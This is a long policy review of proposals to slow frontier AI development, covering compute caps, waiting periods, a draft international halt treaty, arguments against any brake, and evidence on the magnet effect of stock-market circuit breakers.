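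A regulator could lower the cap to 20 percent in steps, for example 50 percent in the first quarter, 35 in the second and 20 in the third. Each step changes one number and needs no new tests or institutions. Dean and Larsen illustrate the choice with a slider that runs from faster to slower. The regulator could raise the cap in the same way if the slowdown proved unnecessary.

However, research computing can still grow under a fixed percentage cap. If the company in the example built enough data centres to multiply its total computing power by 3.3, a 20 percent share would give its researchers as much as they had before the cap. To hold research computing steady, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the amount itself.

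*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on total research computing, a progressive tax on research computing below the cap, and a separate limit on any single training run as a backstop against evasion. The hard cap is meant for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as misaligned models, and the tax is meant for gradual harms that society needs time to adapt to.

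### Whether less computing power means slower research

A cap is useful only if researchers can't easily do without the computing power they lose. Some recent evidence from Anthropic suggests they can't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in the company's research. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Counting that added computing power separately brings AI's share below half.

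Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. In Dean and Larsen's example, the cap leaves research with about 30 percent of its former computing power. If labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 58 percent of its earlier pace, because 0.30^0.45 is roughly 0.58. But AI agents do part of the labour, and they run on the same capped chips. If labour shrank in the same proportion as computing power, progress would fall to 30 percent of its earlier pace. On this formula, the cap would slow software progress by about 40 to 70 percent, at least at first.

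*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the length of tasks that AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length. But the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps speeding up its own research without more chips. The cap is meant to address a danger very close to this, so the result is least reliable for the cases most relevant to the cap.

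Barnett (2025) is more doubtful in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing power went into developing each. His analysis gives little reason to expect a cap to be enough on its own. But the catalogue includes only ideas that worked, while a research budget also covers the many that fail, so his analysis may understate how much a cap on the whole budget would slow a company. Barnett also found that requirements had doubled each year among the innovations that took significant resources. If that continued, a fixed cap would become more restrictive over time.

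### The four options of August 2026

The AI Futures Project had earlier arranged limits of this kind in a sequence for the US government:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. **Minimum shares.** Companies spend at least, say, 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on transparent safety research. The government measures capabilities and adjusts the shares.
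3. **Older models for research.** Companies may use only models below a set capability for AI research. In practice, that could mean models at least nine months old.
4. **A ceiling on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company, which must stay below a limit such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The suggested minimums in the second option leave at most 5 percent of computing power for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent reserved for safety research, so a company that used it to advance capabilities would be giving its discoveries to its rivals. Auditors would therefore not have to make the difficult judgement of whether a project really was safety research.

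This sequence starts with the bluntest restriction and moves to finer ones as the government learns to operate them. Each step therefore depends on the regulator's skill rather than the level of danger, unlike a stock exchange's rule that becomes stricter as prices fall. The group recommended choosing only one of the second and third options, and thought the government might skip the first if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

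The AI Futures Project says the government could require such measures almost immediately. But one reader noted that no existing statute explicitly mentions the allocation of computing power or frontier training runs, and expected an enforceable rule to take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Companies can adopt a limit voluntarily without waiting for a law, but they can also drop it whenever they choose.

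### How much time the limits would buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long the November proposals would delay two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. The table also includes Dean and Larsen's estimate for a compute cap, though their estimate uses a different end point.

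| Restriction | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Applies throughout the period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
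| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15 percent cap on capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and he is highly uncertain about the estimates for the longer wait. Dean and Larsen call theirs a rough estimate.

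Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same forecasting model with superintelligence as the end point. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are longer than those for the first milestone, probably because AI does a growing share of the research between the two, so having to use an older model slows the work more. They are still small, Gould and Bostock explain, because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström reached his figure of 84 days, which he meant to be generous, by assuming no progress during each wait. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes could come from pacing.

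Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to work on safety. The smallest number in the table needs explaining because six weeks is longer than 14 days. A training run uses the methods available when it starts, and researchers keep improving those methods while the run waits. The later run therefore starts with better algorithms and data and produces a better model than the earlier one would have, so the company recovers nearly all the lost time. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new frontier model. Lifland believes the modeling slightly understates the effect of the six weeks.

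Lifland calls the stock of unused improvements a software overhang. The overhang could produce a burst of progress once training resumes, and a rival could steal the improvements before then. He therefore wants rules that slow research as well as postpone training runs.

All these estimates depend on a model of fully automated AI research, which nobody has observed, so forecasters had to choose many of the model's settings by judgement. Gould and Bostock used the same model as Lifland, so their results don't independently confirm his. The estimate for the cap comes from the people who propose the cap. It is also generous to assume that a wait covers every small improvement, as Lifland says himself. Amodei's version applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps. The ranking in the table is more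 believable than the numbers because it follows from how much research each rule lets continue.

An estimate of delay also doesn't show how much safer the extra time would make anyone. Dean and Larsen think that even the year gained from a 15 percent cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that slowing capabilities research may add little. In one of his scenarios, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. But Gan's model sets a deadline for every capability, so it can't be used to estimate what a long slowdown would achieve.

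### Caps and waiting periods compared

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Dean and Lifland (2026) rate compute caps as similar to or slightly better than waiting periods, though they say they may well change their minds. They also compare a freeze, which bars companies from using any model above a chosen capability level for AI research, no matter how old the model is.

A cap takes chips away from researchers on the day it starts. A waiting period has no effect until a company has a new model that it would otherwise have used. But the waiting period's effect should grow as AI takes over more of the research, and it keeps the newest and least understood models from being used to build their successors. Dean and Lifland would ideally combine the two to get both benefits, whereas the August plan had recommended choosing one.

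The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking the internal use of models over capping research computing, mostly as part of a system in which risk assessments decide what a company may do. The preference makes sense in that system because a block would apply only to the model an assessment finds dangerous, while a cap would slow the company's safe and dangerous projects alike. Dean and Lifland were considering the two limits without any such assessment, so part of this disagreement is about whether assessments are good enough to rely on.

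Dean and Lifland consider the choice close enough that advocates should push for whichever limit is significantly more feasible. A company can start a waiting period simply by announcing one, as Anthropic did, but verifying it is harder. Lifland points out that an auditor would have to check that no hidden chips were running the restricted model, and that the company wasn't doing the same research with a model it had released to customers or with a competitor's model. These checks would require much the same records of computing use as a cap does.

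## The cases against graduated triggers: halt now, or build no brake

Capability gates and standing limits make sense only if someone can slow AI development by degrees and doing so is worth the trouble. Some people want a general halt soon because they expect any staged rule to act too late. Others oppose any rule that could stop AI development because they think it would do more damage than it prevents.

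### Why wait for a threshold?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a treaty under which the US and China would lead a worldwide halt. They think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before someone builds it, and that the halt might have to last decades.

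Advocates of an immediate halt give several reasons not to wait for a warning sign. Researchers can't reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so nobody knows how low a threshold has to be. Progress also comes in jumps. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year on average, but one invention, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could carry a model past several stages of a graduated rule between one test and the next.

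Stopping late is also harder than stopping early. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. If the model can do AI research, it may find more efficient training methods that make up for limits on hardware. Meanwhile chips spread to more places, and states may build secret facilities.

Opponents of stages can add that each stage gives companies something to bargain over. A company close to a threshold has the most to gain from persuading a regulator to raise it. The companies' own frameworks lend this some support, since Google DeepMind dropped a numerical threshold and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone. A general halt would leave fewer limits to bargain over, but it wouldn't remove the problem. Scher and colleagues, who do not use this argument themselves, call their own limits best guesses and expect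 negotiators to revise them.

Legislatures are slow, too. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Amodei's earlier plan to begin with transparency laws and use the evidence they produce to justify binding rules later. Amodei then estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away, which left little time to pass even the first law.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

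The treaty limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Total computing in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

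The top limit in this seemingly graduated scheme is below the amount of compute developers had already used to train models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The prohibition would therefore apply from the first day, without anyone having to detect a danger first. People could keep using existing models.

To prevent secret training, the treaty would forbid clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the format the treaty uses, so 16 of them would need about two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations.

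A limit on computing power alone would weaken as training methods improved. If efficiency kept tripling each year, then after three years a run at the legal limit would produce a model that would take 27 times as much computing power to train today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but see no alternative. They think it can be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

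They concede that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It might also already be too late. They judged the treaty technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, and warned that AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on running models as well as training them. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so a treaty drafted today would probably need those more invasive controls.

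### A pause button in the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that relies more on hardware. Its "Compute Pause Button" would prevent any training run above a set amount of computing power. The proposal has a trigger variable and a threshold, but only one stage.

Some advocates of halting now chose to limit computing power because tests of dangerous capabilities can't account for failures that nobody has thought of. Aviation regulators can estimate risk from a long record of accidents and known faults, but AI has no such record. Computing power can be measured, and a limit on it takes effect before a dangerous model exists.

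The button would need three kinds of measures. Chips would have built-in limits on the size of a training run, or would run only with a valid licence. A registry would track chips from factory to owner, and sellers would check who their customers were. Export controls and production quotas would limit how many chips reached the market. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of this, especially the changes to chips, is not ready to use.

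Their threshold would go out of date for the same reason as the treaty's, so an expert panel would lower it when a model matched earlier performance with less computing power. But the panel can only know this by testing capabilities, so setting the threshold would depend on tests that Al Ramiah and colleagues reject as a trigger. They reply that broad tests of ability are enough for this purpose, with a large safety margin, because the panel would not have to identify any particular danger. That is easier than certifying a model as safe, but the panel would still have to decide how large the margin should be.

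### Stopping first and negotiating afterwards

The treaty needs China's agreement. Lifland would have the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests something similar for a single company. The company would stop capabilities research on terms it defined itself, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if others did not follow.

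The blogger Scott Alexander opposes a cruder version of this, in which companies stop alone with no plan for what happens if the race goes on. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the objection in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes depends on a fallback in which safety-minded companies do well in a race. Telling those companies to leave the race damages that fallback. Mowshowitz calls the need for a fallback Alexander's strongest point, but expects that reasonable calls to stop will help on balance even if the race continues.

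Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, that precautions are expensive and a company can take them only if it has a lead. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Irving's version limits the loss of the lead by letting the company resume. However, the company would have to judge whether its rivals were responding, and Irving says that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence.

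A general halt makes more sense than a graduated rule if danger could arrive without usable warning and is bad enough to justify years without better AI. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the delay. The halt also has to be achievable, and they say the political will for it does not exist.

People who favour steps can answer the first point by setting the lowest threshold well below any plausible danger, or by starting with a standing limit that needs no warning. They can also argue that a modest rule in force protects people better than a treaty nobody has signed. Scher and colleagues partly accept this approach, since they would adopt the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building measures. Each new stage would follow as political support allowed, without waiting for a model to look dangerous. The argument from sudden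 jumps remains a serious problem for any scheme whose stages depend on tests.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks is the best-known opponent of building a brake. In October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it against competitors. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups.

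On a podcast in March 2026, he said that Anthropic wants companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a partisan site that shares his view. In August he called a proposed AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported that he predicted long queues for model approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not accept the same constraints. He also thinks AI is too powerful to centralise, and on this view an approval agency is itself a danger because it leaves the technology with a few companies and the officials who license them.

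Defenders of Anthropic have mostly answered the attack on its motives. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys", though his firm owns part of it. The columnist in Fortune's 2026 article argued that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules, and repeated the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. (He conceded that California's new law has made this less true.)

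Motives are hard to establish, and Sacks conceded in March that Anthropic might be acting from ideology. Motives also matter less than he implies, because a rule can protect large companies even if its supporters are sincere. A large company can spread the cost of an approval process over billions in revenue, but a new one can't. Rules that cover only frontier models would spare most startups, but only until they became serious competitors. The objection applies less to compute caps, since they take the most research computing from the companies that have the most. It is therefore strongest against capability gates that depend on an official's approval.

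### Losing to rivals abroad

Sacks's prediction about China gained support in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that it beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It cost roughly 40 percent less, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. The result makes a large and lasting American lead harder to assume, though success at one kind of programming does not show that a model matches its rivals overall.

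The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. The argument applies only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work, so it weakens as Chinese companies do more of their own research.

Some Chinese observers also distrust the motives behind a pause. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic's proposed pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop together under verification, and presents the proposal as part of a broader strategy that includes defence work, cybersecurity and lobbying. The analysis is not government policy, but if Chinese officials also see pacing as an American company's competitive manoeuvre, they have less reason to join, and Sacks's prediction is more likely to come true.

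### Lost benefits and the trouble with restarting

Slowing AI also delays whatever good it would do. Amodei, who wants to slow down, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay means more people will die of diseases that AI could have cured in time.

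The harm from a slowdown depends on how severe it is. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, as saying that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. A treaty that lasted decades would do far more harm.

A pause could also deprive safety researchers of models to study. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and mostly did theory. This argument is somewhat weaker now, because today's models give them much more to study.

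The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears a pause would never really end. AI has advanced quickly because investment keeps growing, but investors are easily scared off, and without their money AI would advance only through the slow improvement of chips. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people won't forget about such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to that of a burning man who refuses water in case he can never get warm again.

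Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also opposes stopping, but for a different reason. In his essay "Press Play To Continue", he argues that the world would probably resume development from a worse position after a pause. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a section-by-section rebuttal, lists the advantages he thinks a pause would throw away: democracies control the chip supply chain, several companies share the lead, and there are few spare chips that a new method could suddenly exploit.

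The rebuttal objects that a pause is meant to buy time for improving the situation, and that nobody has to draw a new hand. In a reply, Leicht admitted that his essay had not developed the idea well, and he explained how the losses would happen. A pause would hurt AI companies financially and shift some of their computing power to other uses. Governments and other determined groups would still want advanced AI, and would look for methods that need fewer chips and attract less attention. Leicht and wolajacy both expect investors to leave, but wolajacy thinks progress would then stall, whereas Leicht thinks it would continue out of sight.

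Leicht also doubts that politicians would pass the pause that safety advocates want. He expects a halt in only one country, without export controls or limits on what companies do internally. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office in March 2026, describes a bill that its sponsors called a reasonable pause. A commenter on the rebuttal pointed out that the bill would ban chip exports to countries without comparable protections, so it includes a form of the export controls Leicht expected to be missing. But the bill has not become law, and Leicht's doubt is about which provisions would survive if it did.

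### Why Leicht still favours pacing

Leicht's objection to a pause does not extend to slowing down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still calls stopping and resuming later from a worse position a blunder, but he treats pacing as a choice of speed. He recommends preparing three kinds of measures and using them in sequence: limits on resources such as computing power, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress may happen in a given time. He warns that resource limits look fairly easy to game. Even so, a slowdown that keeps companies in business and chips in use avoids much of the damage he predicts from a pause. His argument therefore counts mainly against a graduated rule whose final stage stops everything.

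He also gives the best reason to prepare a brake even if one never wants to use it. He expects rapid progress or repeated accidents to eventually frighten politicians into acting, with or without a deal with China. If no good method exists, they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a company or banning all new models. The Task Force made a similar case for planned trading halts, except that in AI the unplanned halt would come from a frightened government.

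Rejecting every brake requires believing either that development at full speed is safe enough or that any available rule would make matters worse. It also requires expecting governments to stay calm after a serious accident. Showing that slowing down has drawbacks is not enough. Supporters of graduated triggers reply that a well-placed trigger imposes little burden until it takes effect, and that *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the option to buy time. Sacks would answer that an agency with that option will use it, and the record of other regulators lends him some support.

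### The disputed questions

Much of the disagreement comes from how people weigh extinction against lost benefits, which evidence can't settle. But the people who want gates, standing limits, an immediate halt or no brake also expect different things to happen, and evidence can bear on six of these expectations:

1. Does announcing a threshold bring the danger sooner? Trading in the minutes before a halt offers some evidence, and so would the dates on which AI companies started training runs once they knew a rule was coming.
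2. How far can capabilities rise between one test and the next? If single discoveries often add two years of progress, a model could skip stages that a designer had spaced for gradual improvement.
3. Is there a trigger variable that tracks danger and that companies can't easily game? Computing power is easier to count than capability, but it reveals less about what a model can do.
4. Do automatic rules make fewer serious mistakes than people using their judgement? Sacks expects officials to block too much, while Westover expects auditors to approve too much.
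5. What does a partial halt cost, and how much of the restricted work moves to another country, company or method?
6. Do pauses end when their restart conditions are met, and what condition is the industry in by then? Grace expects development to resume, wolajacy fears it never will, and Leicht thinks it will resume in more dangerous hands.

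## Does a known threshold hasten the event it is meant to prevent?

If traders know that an exchange will halt trading once prices fall 7 percent, those who plan to sell have a reason to sell at 6 percent. Their selling lowers prices further, which may trigger the halt sooner or cause one that would not otherwise have happened. This is called the magnet effect. In AI development, companies would speed up as they neared a pause threshold, and the rule would bring forward the capabilities it was meant to delay.

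### Traders who fear a closed market

Most later research starts from a model by Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. As Jian and colleagues summarise it, the model has two trading periods and a group of traders who know nothing special about the stock but have to trade for outside reasons, such as a need for cash. The argument has four steps:

1. A large sale pushes the price down against the seller. Without a circuit breaker, a trader therefore sells some shares in each period.
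2. The exchange introduces a rule that halts trading if the price falls far enough. A trader who saves half the sale for later may now find the market closed.
3. When the price nears the threshold, traders move more of their selling into the first period. They accept a worse price in return for certainty.
4. The extra selling pushes the price closer to the threshold and makes a halt more likely.

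Nobody in this model panics. Each trader would rather spread out the sale, and hurries only because the rule has made waiting risky.

Let p be the chance that a halt comes before a trader has finished selling, L the loss from being unable to sell, and c the extra cost of selling early. Selling early is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c. Each trader who sells early raises p for everyone else, which can prompt more early selling.

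### Investors who have to repay their loans

According to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the effect can also arise among investors who trade only because they disagree. An earlier draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes these investors in detail.

The model has one stock, which pays out at the end of the day, and two groups of investors. One group forecasts the payout correctly, while the other's forecast swings with the news, so the second group tends to be more pessimistic than the first after prices have fallen. Whichever group is more optimistic borrows from the other to buy extra shares. During normal trading, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth.

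A halt in this model lasts until the payout, and until then nobody can sell shares to limit a loss. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares might end up unable to repay, so the optimists must clear their debts before trading stops. They sell shares to the pessimists, who buy only at a price they consider fair. The price when trading stops therefore reflects only the pessimists' view, however little wealth they have.

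As an invented example, suppose optimists value a share at $110, pessimists value it at $90, and the optimists own 80 percent of the wealth. The price in normal trading is then about $105, and a halt would take it to $90. If each group owned half the wealth, the normal price would be $99, and the drop would be $9 instead of about $15. So a circuit breaker disturbs the market most when there are few pessimists, which Chen and colleagues found surprising.

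Investors anticipate this, and the optimists start to reduce their debts before the price reaches the threshold. Bad news then lowers the price both by reducing the expected payout and by bringing the halt nearer. The same news therefore moves the price further than it would without the rule, so volatility rises near the threshold. Larger movements make the price more likely to reach it. This effect is negligible far from the threshold and grows as the price falls. It disappears only just above the threshold, where the price would almost certainly have reached it anyway.

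A regulator who relies on records from before a rule existed will therefore underestimate how often the rule will halt trading, and may set the threshold too close to normal prices.

The 2017 draft concluded that halts reduce welfare because they prevent investors from sharing risk. In the published version, Chen and colleagues find that the effect depends on why people trade. A halt does harm by blocking useful trades when people trade mainly to pass risk to someone more willing to bear it, but it can do good when they trade mainly on irrational beliefs, by preventing bets that would have cost them money.

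### Buyers who need time, and traders who hold back

Chen and colleagues deliberately start from a market that works perfectly, whereas Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, consider an imperfect one. *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 1999) summarises their theory. Potential buyers stay away during a wave of selling because they can't tell what price they will pay when their orders go through. Under this theory, a halt gives them time to see how many shares are on offer, which lowers their risk and brings them back, so the price can settle.

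This theory mostly concerns what happens after a halt, while the magnet effect happens before one, so both could hold on the same day. But a seller who expects buyers to return after the halt loses less by waiting and has less reason to hurry, which weakens the magnet effect.

Well-informed traders who think a halt is imminent may also withdraw for a while to keep the price from reaching the threshold. Subrahmanyam raised this possibility in a 1997 paper, according to *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020). The survey also describes a study by Brogaard and Roshak whose results fit this idea. The study covered the 2,000 largest US stocks before and after exchanges introduced trading pauses in 2010.

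### Laboratory markets

An experiment can run the same market with and without a halt, which no stock exchange can do. Ackert and colleagues set up nine markets with eight traders each, nearly all of them master's students at Georgia Tech. They traded certificates that paid a dividend at the end of each three-minute period. Three markets had no circuit breaker. In three others, a large price movement could stop trading for 30 seconds. In the last three, it could close the market for the rest of the period.

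Under the rule, if the price moved 5 to 10 percent from a reference value, an experimenter drew a card that gave a 50 percent chance of a halt. Beyond 10 percent, the chance rose to 90 percent.

Traders who faced a possible closure made about 2.6 trades per minute that the market was open, compared with about 1.9 with 30-second halts and 1.8 with no halts. Most of the difference came from periods in which two of the eight traders had private information about the dividend. In a questionnaire afterwards, traders in the closure markets often said they had hurried, and one "tried to get that first trade in ASAP". No one who faced only temporary halts reported trading earlier, and several said the halts gave them time to think.

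However, neither kind of circuit breaker significantly affected how far prices strayed from the certificates' expected value, or anyone's profits. The experiment supports Subrahmanyam's claim that traders move their trades earlier, but not the further claim that this distorts prices.

Its design also left out market runs, the danger that circuit breakers exist to stop. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) likens a market crash to a bank run, with people selling because they expect others to sell. *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) reports an experiment with 80 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in a laboratory market where such a run could happen.

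Four players each held one asset. In the good state, the asset paid 20 points at the end of the round. In the bad state, everyone who still held the asset had to sell it. The first sale in a round fetched 8 points, the next 6, then 4 and 2, so a player who feared the bad state wanted to sell before the others. Every four seconds, all four players saw a signal about which state they were in. The signal was right 67.5 percent of the time in some sessions and 53 percent in others. In half of the conditions, a circuit breaker froze the market for ten seconds if a second player tried to sell within three seconds of the first. Signals continued during the freeze.

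| | Good signals (67.5 percent right) | Poor signals (53 percent right) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the circuit breaker on the time of the first sale | No significant change | About 3 seconds earlier |
| Effect on the players' welfare, as a share of the maximum | Up 6.7 percentage points | Down 5.6 percentage points |

So the circuit breaker hurried people only when they had little to learn by waiting. The harm in the sessions with poor signals also shrank with practice, to 2.4 points in the second half of the rounds, when it was no longer statistically significant. The benefit in the sessions with good signals grew over the same rounds.

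### The two halts of October 1997

The first market-wide halts in the US give unusually detailed evidence because the Dow nearly reached the threshold once before crossing it. At 1:59 p.m. on October 27, the index came within seven points of the 350-point threshold, then recovered about 70 points. It fell again and crossed the threshold at 2:36.

To separate the threshold's effect from that of an ordinary falling market, Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, compared orders for 100 New York stocks in three half-hours: one before the near miss, one before the actual halt, and an earlier one when the index was further from the threshold. If the threshold attracted selling, the signs should appear in the two half-hours near it but not in the earlier one.

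The only sign that clearly passed this test was that investors cancelled unusually large buy orders in the last nine minutes of both half-hours near the threshold. Nothing similar happened in the earlier half-hour. Orders to sell at once were also more frequent near the threshold, but the earlier half-hour had a similar burst, and at one point its orders were larger. Goldstein and Kavajecz concluded that most of what they saw was hard to tell apart from the heavy trading of any steep decline.

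They also found limited support for Greenwald and Stein. During the half-hour halt, investors cancelled more orders than they placed. The new buy orders were closer to the current price than the cancelled ones, which could help support prices when the market reopened, but fewer buy orders remained at much lower prices to slow a larger fall.

The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) examined both trading halts on October 27 and drew on interviews with the busiest firms. It found mixed evidence of a magnet effect before the first halt. Some buyers pulled back and a few institutions sold faster, but trading volume did not surge and no firm reported panic selling.

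Prices fell faster before the second halt than before the first. Stocks in the S&P 500 had fallen by 0.01 percent a minute in the morning and 0.03 percent a minute in the run-up to the first halt. After trading resumed, they fell by 0.10 percent a minute until they reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Nearly all the firms said that this threshold had a strong magnet effect and that a second halt was virtually inevitable once trading resumed. Selling may also have moved to the futures market, where traders could complete their orders faster in the time they had left.

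Even so, the fall did not speed up steadily. It was steepest at around 3:12, 3:14 and 3:24, and eased just before reaching the threshold at 3:30. SEC staff concluded that the second threshold may have had a magnet effect, but that a single event could not prove it.

Traders did not hurry much before the first halt, which was going to last half an hour, but apparently did before the second, which was going to last until the next morning. This matches the experiment by Ackert and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect, because by 3:06 traders had also just been through the first halt in the rule's history and knew that the market was still falling.

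### The four halts of March 2020

Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from the 15-minute halts of March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges reported in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the reverse of a magnet effect. It added that after trading resumed, returns on average stabilised and selling pressure eased. The federation represents the exchanges that run circuit breakers, and its chief executive presented the results as proof that the US rules are well designed.

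Kodres, writing soon after the halts, thought that prices fell faster as they approached the threshold and that the magnet effect was "in play". She looked mainly at the path of prices and acknowledged that it was hard to say what would have happened without the rule.

Chen's group looked beyond the four halts. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that they used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose faster the closer the market came, as their model predicts. Chen saw no obvious signs in March 2020 that the market had stopped working, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

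These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The exchanges' association studied individual companies near the bottom of the S&P 500 and just outside it, while Chen's group studied index futures. A trader in a hurry would choose futures because they are quicker to sell, and SEC staff thought traders had done this in 1997. So traders could have held back in the smaller stocks while rushing to sell futures, although neither study tested this.

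Four halts are also too few to support a firm conclusion, and the one on March 16 adds little evidence. The index reached the threshold one second after the market opened, so nobody had time during the trading day to rush to trade before the halt.

### Taiwan's price limits and Europe's short interruptions

Halts and limits in single stocks are far more common than market-wide halts, so they provide larger samples. In one of the best-known studies, Cho and colleagues (2003) used intraday prices from the Taiwan exchange, where a stock may not move beyond a set daily limit. Sifat and Mohamad report that the study found a magnet effect and that many later researchers copied its method. The model lets each price change depend on the previous three and volatility vary over time, so it partly accounts for ordinary momentum.

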